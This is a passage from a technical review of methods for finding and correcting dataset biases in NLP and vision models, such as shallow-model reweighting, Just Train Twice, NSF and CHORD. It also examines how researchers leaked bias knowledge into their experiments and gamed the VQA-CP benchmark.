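In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues limit the size of the network instead. They train their shallow model, TinyBERT, on the whole training set. It has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and reached 67% on MNLI, compared with BERT's 84%. On HANS it labelled 99.8% of the entailments correctly but 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it relied on word overlap in almost every case.

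Sanh and colleagues also read 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted "entailment" and the two sentences shared at least five words. These two biases, which researchers had taken years to document, accounted for 86% of the confident errors. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of "contradiction", a pattern not on their list.

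Training BERT with the product of experts, using TinyBERT as the bias-only model, raised accuracy on the HANS traps from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the true entailments and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. In a test with an artificial label code, accuracy also dropped when the code was almost always right, because the shallow model made very few errors and so left the main model few examples to learn from.

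Learning from Failure (LfF) uses two full-size networks that Nam and colleagues train side by side. The biased network is trained with a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p(y)^q) / q

Here p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss, which determines how much an example changes the network's weights, is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p(y)^q. When q is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 if p(y) is 0.9 and 0.20 if p(y) is 0.1. The network therefore learns mainly from examples that are already easy for it.

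When the main network is trained, each example's weight is the biased network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. For example, losses of 0.05 for the biased network and 0.5 for the main one give a weight of 0.09, while losses of 3 and 1 give 0.75. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% biased examples, LfF reached 63.4% accuracy on unbiased test data, slightly more than the 59.7% of Group DRO, which was trained with bias labels.

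Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model without the special loss for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong, which they call the error set. Then they train a second model on data that repeats each of these examples many times. The first model's confidence doesn't affect how often an example is repeated. On Waterbirds, with settings tuned on validation data that had bias labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. LfF reached 78.0%.

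Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set as the second model trained. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. The more frequent updates probably did worse because a model's errors no longer indicate the bias once the model has begun to correct for it.

A shallow model can also be confident in a label that no biased feature points to. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces one such problem to the way classifiers divide probability among labels. Suppose an MNLI example is neutral and has neither a negation word nor much word overlap. A shallow model that has learned to associate negation with "contradiction" and overlap with "entailment" will give both labels a low probability, which leaves a high probability for "neutral". The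 method then mistakenly treats the example as biased.

Jeon and colleagues train a separate yes-or-no classifier, or bias expert, for each label. The expert for "entailment" gives more weight to entailment examples that are easy for a small auxiliary model and to other examples that are hard for that model. Compared with the shallow model of Sanh and colleagues, the experts were on average more confident on biased examples and less confident on anti-biased ones. HANS accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.7%. When they replaced the experts with three ordinary multi-label classifiers, HANS accuracy dropped to 68.5%, so most of the gain came from separating the labels. The gain was smallest on PAWS, which is consistent with their explanation because QQP has only two labels.

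| Method | How the shallow model is kept weak | What raises an example's weight | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Small random sample of the data | Low probability for the correct label | A small sample teaches the bias but not the task |
| Sanh and colleagues | Small network | Confident error | A small network learns mostly biases |
| LfF | Loss that favours easy examples | Higher loss than the main network's | The bias is easier than the task |
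| Just Train Twice | Short training | Any error | A briefly trained model fits biased examples first |
| Bias Experts | Small yes-or-no classifier for each label | Low probability from the expert for that label | Each label has its own easy patterns |

### How accurate the marking is

Researchers can check how well a method marks examples when the dataset has bias labels. Recall is the share of a group that the method marks, and precision is the share of marked examples that belong to the group. Liu and colleagues measured both for the group on which an ordinary model does worst. That group is waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA, and neutral pairs with a negation word in MultiNLI. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The size of the error set in the last column is calculated from the other three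 figures.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Group's share of training data | Error set's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | about 11% |

Recall is high but precision is low on every dataset. The results are weakest on MultiNLI, where the error set contains almost a third of the training data. A random selection of that size would catch about 30% of the group, and the error set catches only a little more than twice that share.

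Low precision is partly due to base rates, since a small error rate on a very large group produces many false alarms. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives an example with another signal, which flags Waterbirds images whose classification by a fully trained model is fragile. It flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two anti-biased groups and just 7.3% of the landbirds on land, but its precision was 36.6%. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and only 240 anti-biased images, so that 7.3% amounts to about 255 false alarms, more than the total number of anti-biased images.

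The 19.1% figure for Waterbirds also understates how well Just Train Twice marks anti-biased examples, because it covers only the worst group. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. We can combine these ratios with the group sizes to estimate the make-up of the error set and the effect of counting each marked image 50 times in training.

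| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share of total weight if marked images count 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (anti-biased) | 56 | 1% | 19% | 14% |
| Landbirds on water (anti-biased) | 184 | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | 1% | 21% |

Almost half of the error set is therefore anti-biased. Imprecise marking can still help because the weights raise waterbirds on land from 1% of the training signal to 14% and lower landbirds on land, the group that contributes most to the shortcut, from 73% to 21%. Marking anti-biased examples at a higher rate than the rest is enough to produce a shift in this direction.

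Precision still limits the worst group's share of the training signal. However heavily the second model's training weights the error set, that share can't exceed the group's share of the error set, which is 19% on Waterbirds and 2% on MultiNLI. This may be one reason worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points on Waterbirds and by less than 5 on MultiNLI.

Two further tests on Waterbirds support the view that worst-group accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the error set. Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%. The background in those images points to the right label, so they are false alarms by the definition of bias, but including them improved worst-group accuracy.

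### Hard, rare and mislabelled examples

Liu and colleagues think the waterbirds on water got into the error set because waterbirds are rare. Only 23% of the training images show one, so a briefly trained model tends to answer "landbird". Blond women are overrepresented in the CelebA error set because blond hair is also rare, even though relying on gender would give the right label for them. In these datasets, giving extra weight to the rare label helps because it corrects an imbalance that also hurts the worst group. Part of the improvement therefore has nothing to do with finding the bias.

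Mislabelled examples are more troublesome, because a method that raises the weight of high-loss examples cannot separate them from anti-biased ones. A network fits correctly labelled examples early and memorises wrongly labelled ones slowly, so a mislabelled example has a high loss for most of training, as an anti-biased one does. According to the X-ray paper, generalized cross-entropy, the loss that LfF uses to build a biased network, was first used for training on data with wrong labels. Raising the weight of mislabelled examples may teach the main model the annotators' mistakes.

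Examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the bias. A waterbird half hidden by reeds may confuse a model whatever the background. Fazla and Hashemi argue that the usual difficulty scores combine difficulty caused by the bias with difficulty caused by the task, and that the bias has the larger effect. They tested one such score, EL2N, by training only on the hardest 10% of examples by that score. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, another image set with known biases, where ordinary training on all the data reached 66.0%. Discarding too many biased examples may explain some of this shortfall, because it creates an imbalance in the other direction.

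Fazla and Hashemi train two models in turn to measure separately how hard each example is to solve from the bias and from the genuine features. They train the first to exaggerate the bias by giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss. Its average loss on an example over training measures how hard that example is to solve from the bias. They then freeze this model and train the second in combination with it, much as in the product of experts. The second model's average loss measures how hard the example is to solve from the genuine features. On Waterbirds, researchers can check the second model's scores against those of a model trained on birds cut out of their backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest scores from the second model, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

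An ordinary model trained on 10% of the data, selected using both scores, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. The selection still draws at random from the examples that are hard to classify using the bias, so it can include mislabelled examples.

### Looking for structure in learned features

More recent methods examine a trained model's features, the list of numbers that the network computes for each image or sentence and then classifies in its final layer. NSF, the method in *Let Samples Speak*, computes the average features of each class, called the centroid, and marks the examples closer to another class's centroid than to their own. If the background strongly influences the features, a waterbird on land will be close to the landbirds.

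The paper proves when this works in a simple model. The label y and the biased feature a are each +1 or −1, and they agree in a share ρ of the examples. The features are (B·a, y) plus noise, where B is the strength of the bias and the genuine feature has strength 1. The centroid of class y is then y·((2ρ − 1)B, 1), apart from the noise coordinates, which average to zero. Comparing distances shows that every anti-biased example is closer to the wrong centroid, and every biased example to the right one, if

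(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

This has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning the bias first, with B² in place of the ratio of the two strengths. A method that looks at features therefore still needs the bias to be strong and frequent, and *Let Samples Speak* lists weaker biases as a limitation. The marked examples are also still errors in the sense that a classifier that always picks the nearest centroid would get them wrong.

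NSF adds a check on the marks. Within each class, it averages the marked and unmarked examples separately and takes the midpoint, where the influence of the bias should roughly cancel. It then rescales the features to bring all the class's examples closer to that midpoint, and keeps a marked example only if the rescaling moves it back to its labelled class. In principle this should catch many labelling mistakes, since a landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" still looks like a landbird once the background has less influence. Finally, NSF retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from the two sets. When random groups replaced the marked and unmarked groups for learning the rescaling, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.1% to 74.0%.

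In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a bias in the features of several models, because one model's features may not show it clearly. Their method, CHORD, applies the centroid rule to the features of the model being corrected and to those of other pretrained networks, such as CLIP and DINO for images. This gives one candidate split of every class into two groups for each network. CHORD then applies the check from NSF to each candidate split, using only the features of the model being corrected, and retrains that model's last layer with extra weight on the examples that pass. Both NSF and CHORD use validation data for these steps, without its bias labels.

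| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Group DRO (uses bias labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CHORD matches or beats Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where errors were least informative. The large gap on CivilComments overstates CHORD's advantage, because Group DRO cannot handle that dataset's overlapping demographic groups and was given only a label for whether a comment mentioned any of them.

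Experiments on CelebA suggest that the check contributes more than the centroid rule. When Li, Liu and colleagues used the model's errors instead of the centroid rule to mark examples, and retrained directly on a balanced mix, worst-group accuracy was 44.4%. With the same errors and the check, but no other networks, it was 82.3%, compared with 84.3% for the centroid rule in the same setting. The other networks' proposals also matter, since replacing them all with random splits of the same size lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%.

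A test on recordings of emotional speech comes closer to the problem of unknown bias, because the researchers did not choose one bias in advance. They trained a single model with CHORD and measured its worst-group accuracy with the speakers grouped in five ways: by sex, by race, by age (divided two ways), and by sex and race combined. Worst-group accuracy rose under all five groupings, from 59.6% to 67.0% on average.

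CHORD can only give extra weight to examples that the model under correction places closer to the wrong centroid. If another network identifies an anti-biased example that this model places correctly, CHORD gives it no extra weight. CHORD also leaves the rest of the model frozen, so it cannot help if ordinary training never produced usable features for the real task. Its additional networks were trained on large outside datasets, so CHORD uses more information than the biased training set contains.

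## What the 2020 experiment withheld and what it found

Utama and colleagues' shallow model needs no description of the bias. To test it fairly, they also had to keep that description out of every other step that shaped the trained model. Their rule was to use each challenge test set "strictly for evaluation" and to ignore the matching bias type during training. They applied this rule to three dataset pairs: MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS, and FEVER with FEVER-Symmetric.

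### The withholding protocol

The experiment had five stages, with different information available at each.

1. **Method design.** The researchers knew about all three biases from published work. The three losses they adopted had already raised scores on these or similar challenge sets. They also had results from an artificial bias, the number code they had added to MNLI hypotheses.
2. **Shallow-model training.** The shallow model received a random sample of labelled training pairs. It received no overlap features, no list of telltale phrases and no challenge examples.
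3. **Hyperparameter choice.** The researchers looked at the shallow model's accuracy and confidence on the rest of the training data. They did not consult the challenge sets.
4. **Main training.** The main model received the training data and the shallow model's probabilities, but no bias type. Its learning rate and number of epochs were either BERT's defaults or settings from earlier papers on known biases.
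5. **Final test.** The researchers scored the finished models on the challenge sets and on ordinary held-out data, averaging five runs.

In the third stage, Utama and colleagues chose the shallow model using their two conditions: 60% to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples, and over 90% of predictions with a probability above 0.9. Had they used HANS scores, they could have picked the shallow model that led to the best score. They searched 20 combinations, pairing one to five epochs with samples of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples. For FEVER, they settled on 500 examples and five epochs.

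The conditions came from the number-code experiment. In that experiment, a shallow model trained for three epochs on 2,000 examples scored 61% on ordinary MNLI pairs, 98% on pairs where the code was always right and 8% on pairs where it was always wrong. A model trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples relied on the code to a similar degree (93% and 5%), but its confidence was low and it scored only 40% on ordinary pairs. The rule therefore selects a shallow model that resembles one known to rely on an artificial shortcut, without using any information about word overlap.

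The accuracy condition is less informative on QQP than on MNLI. Guessing on MNLI gives about 33% accuracy, so a model that reaches 60% has learned something. QQP has two labels, and the ordinary model's scores imply that between 59% and 68% of the pairs are non-duplicates. A model that confidently answered "non-duplicate" every time could therefore meet or nearly meet both conditions without learning about word overlap. The chosen sample size was the largest in the range for MNLI and the smallest for the other two tasks, so a wider search might have led to different choices. Utama and colleagues do not explain how they would choose between several combinations that met both conditions.

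### Scores with and without the bias type

The results show each loss with a hand-built bias-only model, with the shallow model, and with the shallow model plus annealing, which gradually restores weight to the examples marked as biased. The first four columns give accuracy in percent. The PAWS columns give F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall for one label.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS duplicates (F1) | PAWS non-duplicates (F1) |
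|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting, bias known | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting, bias withheld | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting, withheld, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Product of experts, bias known | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts, bias withheld | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
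| Product of experts, withheld, annealed | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 59.8 |
| Confidence regularization, bias known | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 49.0 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularization, bias withheld | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 33.1 |
| Confidence regularization, withheld, annealed | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 48.8 | 28.7 |

Reweighting raised accuracy on HANS by 7.7 points when the bias was known and by 7.1 points when it was withheld. On FEVER-Symmetric, the gains were 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. The shallow model therefore provided most of the improvement that the hand-built model did.

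The remaining differences are too small to rank the methods, since HANS scores vary a good deal between runs and Utama and colleagues give no standard deviations. The test part of the second version of FEVER-Symmetric released by Schuster and colleagues has only 712 pairs, so a gap of 0.9 points amounts to about six pairs. The 2020 paper's HANS figures are also not fully consistent. For reweighting with the bias withheld, the accuracies on the six parts of HANS average 69.8%, but the main results give 68.6%.

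Those six parts also show how much the model still relied on the shortcut. Reweighting raised accuracy from 51.8% to 73.3% on traps that rearranged the premise's words, from 7.4% to 34.5% on traps whose hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 14.5% to 42.3% on traps whose hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise. The last two results are still below the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on true entailments fell from 98% to 90%.

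### What the PAWS gain amounts to

On PAWS, reweighting raised the F1 score on non-duplicates by 52.3 points without the bias type, compared with 33.6 points with it, and lowered the F1 score on duplicates by only 5 points. These results seem to be the best evidence for withholding the bias type, but the F1 score on duplicates can fall only slightly even when recall falls a lot. A model that answers "duplicate" less often misses more duplicates but also produces fewer false positives, and these changes partly cancel in the F1 score.

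We can recover the recall from the published scores. Let E be the share of all pairs that the model gets wrong, and let C be the share that have a given label and that it gets right. For that label,

F1 = 2C / (2C + E), so C = E · F1 / (2(1 − F1))

The values of C for duplicates and non-duplicates, plus E, must add up to 1, which determines all three. For ordinary BERT, they are about 30%, 7% and 63%. *Mind the Trade-off* reports that ordinary BERT got 96.9% of the duplicates and 9.8% of the non-duplicates right. Both figures imply that about 31% of the test pairs are duplicates. Dividing each value of C by its group's share of the test pairs gives the accuracies below. The same method gives overall accuracy on ordinary QQP data.

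| Training | PAWS duplicates (%) | PAWS non-duplicates (%) | Mean of the two (%) | QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 97 | 10 | 53 | 91 |
| Reweighting, bias known | 79 | 38 | 58 | 90 |
| Reweighting, bias withheld | 49 | 66 | 58 | 83 |
| Reweighting, withheld, annealed | 62 | 52 | 57 | 85 |
| Product of experts, bias known | 71 | 50 | 60 | 89 |
| Product of experts, bias withheld | 50 | 65 | 58 | 84 |
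| Product of experts, withheld, annealed | 66 | 49 | 58 | 86 |
| Confidence regularization, bias known | 91 | 19 | 55 | 89 |
| Confidence regularization, bias withheld | 90 | 21 | 55 | 88 |
| Confidence regularization, withheld, annealed | 92 | 17 | 55 | 89 |

These are estimates, since the published F1 scores are rounded averages over several runs, but they agree closely with accuracies reported elsewhere. *Mind the Trade-off* reports 71.0% and 49.9% for the product of experts with the bias known. Jeon and colleagues report 85.2% on QQP for annealed reweighting.

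With the bias withheld, reweighting lowered accuracy on true duplicates in PAWS from 97% to about 49%. Mean accuracy across the two labels rose from 53% to 58%, the same as with the bias known; random guessing would give 50%. Most of the change is therefore a shift from answering "duplicate" to answering "non-duplicate". The models no longer answer "duplicate" whenever the words overlap, which is the aim of debiasing, but they still distinguish duplicates from non-duplicates poorly. Withholding the bias type made the shift larger, which is not evidence that the models learned the task better.

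### The cost on ordinary data

Debiasing lowered accuracy more on two of the three tasks when the bias type was withheld. Reweighting lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.0 point with the bias known and by 3.1 points with it withheld. On QQP, the error rate rose from about 9% to about 10% with the bias known, but to about 17% with it withheld. Utama and colleagues suspect this is because the shallow model marks more examples as biased. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy the least, by 0.6 points on MNLI and about 3 on QQP, but it also changed the PAWS results least.

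FEVER was an exception. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.2% with reweighting and to 87.9% with confidence regularization, although neither method used prior knowledge of the bias. The paper does not explain why.

Annealing is meant to reduce these costs. At step t of T, it replaces the shallow model's probability for each label j with

p_b(j)^α / Σ_k p_b(k)^α, where α = 1 − (1 − a) · t/T

The exponent α falls linearly from 1 to the chosen minimum a, which was 0.8 in the main experiments. If the shallow model gives a QQP pair's correct label a probability of 0.95, the pair's weight starts at 0.05. By the last step, the weight is about 0.09 if a is 0.8, 0.15 if a is 0.6, and 0.50 if a is 0. When a is 0, every pair ends with the same weight, so the last step is ordinary training with the loss halved.

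In the two tasks where debiasing hurt accuracy, annealing with a set to 0.8 recovered only part of the loss: 0.9 of the 3.1 points that reweighting had lost on MNLI, and roughly 2.5 of the 8 points lost on QQP. Annealing raised HANS accuracy by 1.1 points with reweighting but lowered it by 1.7 with the product of experts. On PAWS, it undid some of the debiasing, lowering accuracy on non-duplicates from about 66% to 52% with reweighting.

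Utama and colleagues also tried six values of a on PAWS, from 1.0 to 0.0. The challenge scores declined as a decreased, remained reasonable down to 0.6, and returned to the level of ordinary training at 0. A model can therefore still learn the shortcut late in training, even if the biased examples had much lower weights at the start, so they recommend moderate values such as 0.6 or 0.8.

### Transfer to other inference datasets

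A challenge set covers one bias, so Utama and colleagues also tested their MNLI models on four other datasets for the same task. SICK tests how the meanings of words combine in a sentence. RTE combines data from three early textual entailment competitions, the GLUE diagnostic set covers a range of linguistic phenomena, and SciTail comes from science questions. They did not train or tune the models further for these datasets. They compared only versions of confidence regularization, and the known-bias version used the hand-built overlap features.

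| Dataset | Ordinary BERT (%) | Bias known (%) | Bias withheld (%) | Withheld, annealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RTE | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.2 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 66.4 |

The version designed with knowledge of the bias scored below ordinary training on RTE and the diagnostic set, while both versions designed without it improved on all four datasets. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once generalizes better than targeting one. They connect this to another 2020 finding, in reading comprehension, where models debiased against a single bias did much worse on other datasets.

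The direction of the result fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak. The average gain was 1.1 points with the bias withheld and 0.4 with it known, and SICK accounts for most of the difference. Without SICK, the averages are 0.4 and 0.1. Changes of half a point could easily come from variation between runs, for which the paper gives no figures. On SciTail, the known-bias version did best. Specifying the bias in advance does not always hurt transfer. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their known-bias methods on 12 inference datasets and reported better transfer overall.

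The test also cannot show which biases changed. The four datasets may share some of MNLI's biases, so a model that stops relying on a shared bias could lose accuracy on them. Utama and colleagues did not report their main models' scores on a test for MNLI's hypothesis-only bias, although *Mind the Trade-off* had used one. *Debiasing Masks* (2022) later evaluated MNLI models on both HANS and a subset for negation words. A second challenge set of this kind would have tested the claim about several biases more directly.

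### Comparing against copied figures

The comparison with known-bias methods has a weakness unrelated to withholding. For MNLI and FEVER, Utama and colleagues took the known-bias scores from other papers but calculated the gains by subtracting the score of their own ordinary BERT, even though those papers had different baselines. The table below recalculates each known-bias gain using the baseline from the paper that reported the score.

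| Challenge set and loss | Known-bias gain as printed in 2020 | Known-bias gain over its own baseline | Gain with the bias withheld, no annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, reweighting | +7.7 | +6.8 | +7.1 |
| HANS, product of experts | +6.4 | +5.5 | +7.0 |
| HANS, confidence regularization | +7.6 | +8.0 | +6.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, reweighting | +3.4 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, product of experts | +3.1 | +9.8 | +2.1 |
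| FEVER-Symmetric, confidence regularization | +3.1 | +1.8 | +3.0 |

The gain of 9.8 points comes from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, whose ordinary BERT scored only 56.5%, a typical score on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric. In *Mind the Trade-off*, ordinary BERT scored 57.9% on the first version and 64.4% on the second. The 2020 baseline of 63.1% is much closer to the second score, so the product-of-experts row probably compares results from two different test sets. *Mind the Trade-off* measured a gain of 1.1 points for the product of experts on the second version.

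The reweighting row for FEVER has a different problem. The 2020 paper lists 84.6% accuracy on ordinary data and 66.5% on the challenge set, and credits both figures to Schuster and colleagues. They reported the 84.6%, but their challenge-set result was 61.6%. The 66.5% matches the second-version result in *Mind the Trade-off*, where accuracy on ordinary data was 85.5%. Three years later, Jeon and colleagues repeated the mismatched pair in their own comparison, with the same credit.

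Correcting these errors does not change the finding that the two approaches perform about equally well. The version without the bias type is then ahead in four of the six rows, or five if the product of experts is compared on the second version of FEVER-Symmetric. But the margins are too small to show that it is better. Two implementations of the product of experts, both built with knowledge of the word-overlap bias, differed by more than that on HANS. The one by Clark and colleagues gained 5.5 points, while the one in *Mind the Trade-off* gained 8.1.

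The QQP comparison is more reliable. The paper doesn't credit those known-bias scores to another group, and the converted accuracies for the product of experts and confidence regularization nearly match those in *Mind the Trade-off*. The scores probably come from the same models, measured with F1 instead of accuracy. Mixed baselines are therefore unlikely to explain the large extra drop in performance on ordinary QQP data.

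### Where knowledge of the biases got in

The check on ten shallow models used both known MNLI biases. Utama and colleagues concede the apparent conflict in a footnote, but argue that they needed the check to validate the models. The check would have leaked information if they had used it to choose the sample size or discard models. However, their stated tuning rule doesn't depend on it, and they could identify the one failed model from its 33% accuracy alone. The check therefore has little bearing on the HANS result. It is also only suggestive evidence of bias, because any two classifiers with some skill tend to do well on many of the same examples.

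The annealing parameter is a more serious leak. Utama and colleagues state that they tuned it without the challenge sets, but they give no rule based on training data that would lead to 0.8. The evidence for recommending 0.6 or 0.8 comes from the later experiment on PAWS. Someone facing an unidentified bias could not run that experiment, and could not tell from accuracy on ordinary data that a lower value was bringing the shortcut back. This weakens the recommendation and, to a lesser extent, the annealed results. However, the results without annealing don't depend on the parameter, and they are enough to support the main finding.

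The main model's settings also came partly from work on known biases. For example, the five epochs used for the product of experts on MNLI follow He and colleagues. This probably matters little, because Clark and colleagues used BERT's default settings on HANS and chose settings on the test set for only one method, a variant of the learned-mixin that Utama and colleagues did not adopt.

Knowledge of the biases had the most influence on the method's design. Utama and colleagues expected a shallow model to find biases because researchers commonly describe them as "simple surface patterns". That description summarizes the biases people had already found, including those used in the final test. Keeping the words "word overlap" out of training does not remove this information, since the shallow model was built to find such patterns.

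The artificial number code provides some independent support because misleading examples were much more common for it than for word overlap. When the code was right in 90% of the examples that had one, the training data contained nearly 12,000 examples with a misleading code, whereas MNLI has only 261 non-entailments with complete word overlap. Ordinary BERT first followed the code almost completely but eventually reached 61.7% accuracy on pairs where it was always wrong. Despite the differences between the two biases, the tuning conditions that Utama and colleagues derived from the code produced a useful shallow model for overlap. Both shortcuts are easy for BERT to learn, however, so the experiment supports using the method on an undisclosed type of bias only when the bias is easy to learn. It did not test a bias that BERT learns slowly.

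## Why challenge test sets are kept for evaluation only

Keeping a challenge test set for evaluation only, as Utama and colleagues set out to do, means following three rules:

- Researchers do not train on the set, or on new examples generated in the same way.
- They do not use scores on the set to choose settings, stopping times, checkpoints or random seeds.
- They do not design the method around quirks in the set's construction.

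Researchers can break any one of these rules while keeping the other two. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did, breaks the training rule even if every setting stays at its default.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that BERT does significantly better on HANS when trained on MNLI for more than 10 epochs. Its experiments still used three epochs, as earlier work had. Switching to longer training because it raised the HANS score would have broken the tuning rule, even with no HANS examples in training and no change to the method.

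Clark and colleagues showed how much a design choice can raise a test score on its own. They tested their methods on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a distractor sentence to each passage, one that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. Their bias-only model favoured sentences that shared distinctive words with the question. With this model, the product of experts raised the F1 score (here, word overlap with the correct answer) from 42.5 to 44.4. The distractors never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, so Clark and colleagues also tried a bias-only model that ignored numbers and pronouns. The score rose to 47.2, more than doubling the gain, although they had neither trained nor tuned the product of experts on the test set.

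Experiments on known biases let researchers design with knowledge of the bias type, such as a preference for sentences that share words with the question, because it describes what models learn from the training data. They still may not use facts about the test set alone, such as its missing numbers and pronouns. An experiment that simulates unknown bias has to rule out both kinds of knowledge.

### How researchers gamed VQA-CP

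In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a list of more than a thousand. It can often guess from the question alone because, for example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark (CP stands for "changing priors") penalises such guessing.

Its makers started with VQA v2, a standard dataset, and changed which examples were for training and which for testing. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the examples that shared both a type and an answer, and assigned the groups at random to the two sets. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example that if 80% of bananas are yellow in the training data, only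 20% are yellow in the test data.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three faults in how researchers used this benchmark. First, most methods exploited its known construction. A VQA model should estimate the probability of an answer from the question and the image, but many methods also relied on the question's type and on each type having different common answers in the training and test sets. One even used the type annotations that the benchmark's makers had used to build the split. Such methods would fail or need considerable rework if the bias came from another source, such as the objects in the image.

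Researchers also selected models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. This can produce a model that reverses the training frequencies even if nobody designed it to, since settings that have this effect get high test scores.

The third fault was in how researchers checked performance on ordinary data. A debiased model should still do well on data like its training data, but most researchers retrained the model on VQA v2 before testing this, so they tested a different model. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that reverses answer frequencies has little effect there, so the test doesn't reveal that the method lowers accuracy on data like the original training data.

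To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues built methods that have no practical use. One of them ignores the image and uses only the question's type. It counts how often each answer occurs for that type in training, then answers at random with those frequencies inverted. If "yes" is nine times as common as "no" in training, it answers "no" nine times as often as "yes". It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published methods in the comparison. On 8,000 examples held out from the training data, its scores fell to 55.36% and 11.12%.

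Another method took an ordinary trained model and always replaced its top answer with its second choice.

| Accuracy (%) | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other | Held-out: yes/no | Held-out: number | Held-out: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 79.45 | 49.59 | 55.66 |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 70.10 | 32.79 | 10.55 |
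| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 55.36 | 11.12 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary model, top answer masked | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 44.12 | 25.00 | 20.85 |

Masking the top answer nearly doubled the yes/no score on the test set, but halved the score on "other" questions and reduced overall held-out accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%. (The yes/no scores with and without masking add up to more than 100%, mainly because VQA scoring can give credit for both answers when annotators disagree.)

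Those two methods are deliberately absurd, but Teney and colleagues also tested one that resembles published work. It pairs training questions with random images and penalises the model for scoring the original correct answer highly, because the image no longer supports that answer. A parameter, λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty | Test, all questions (%) | Test, "other" questions (%) | Held-out, all questions (%) | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 (%) |
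|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.82 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
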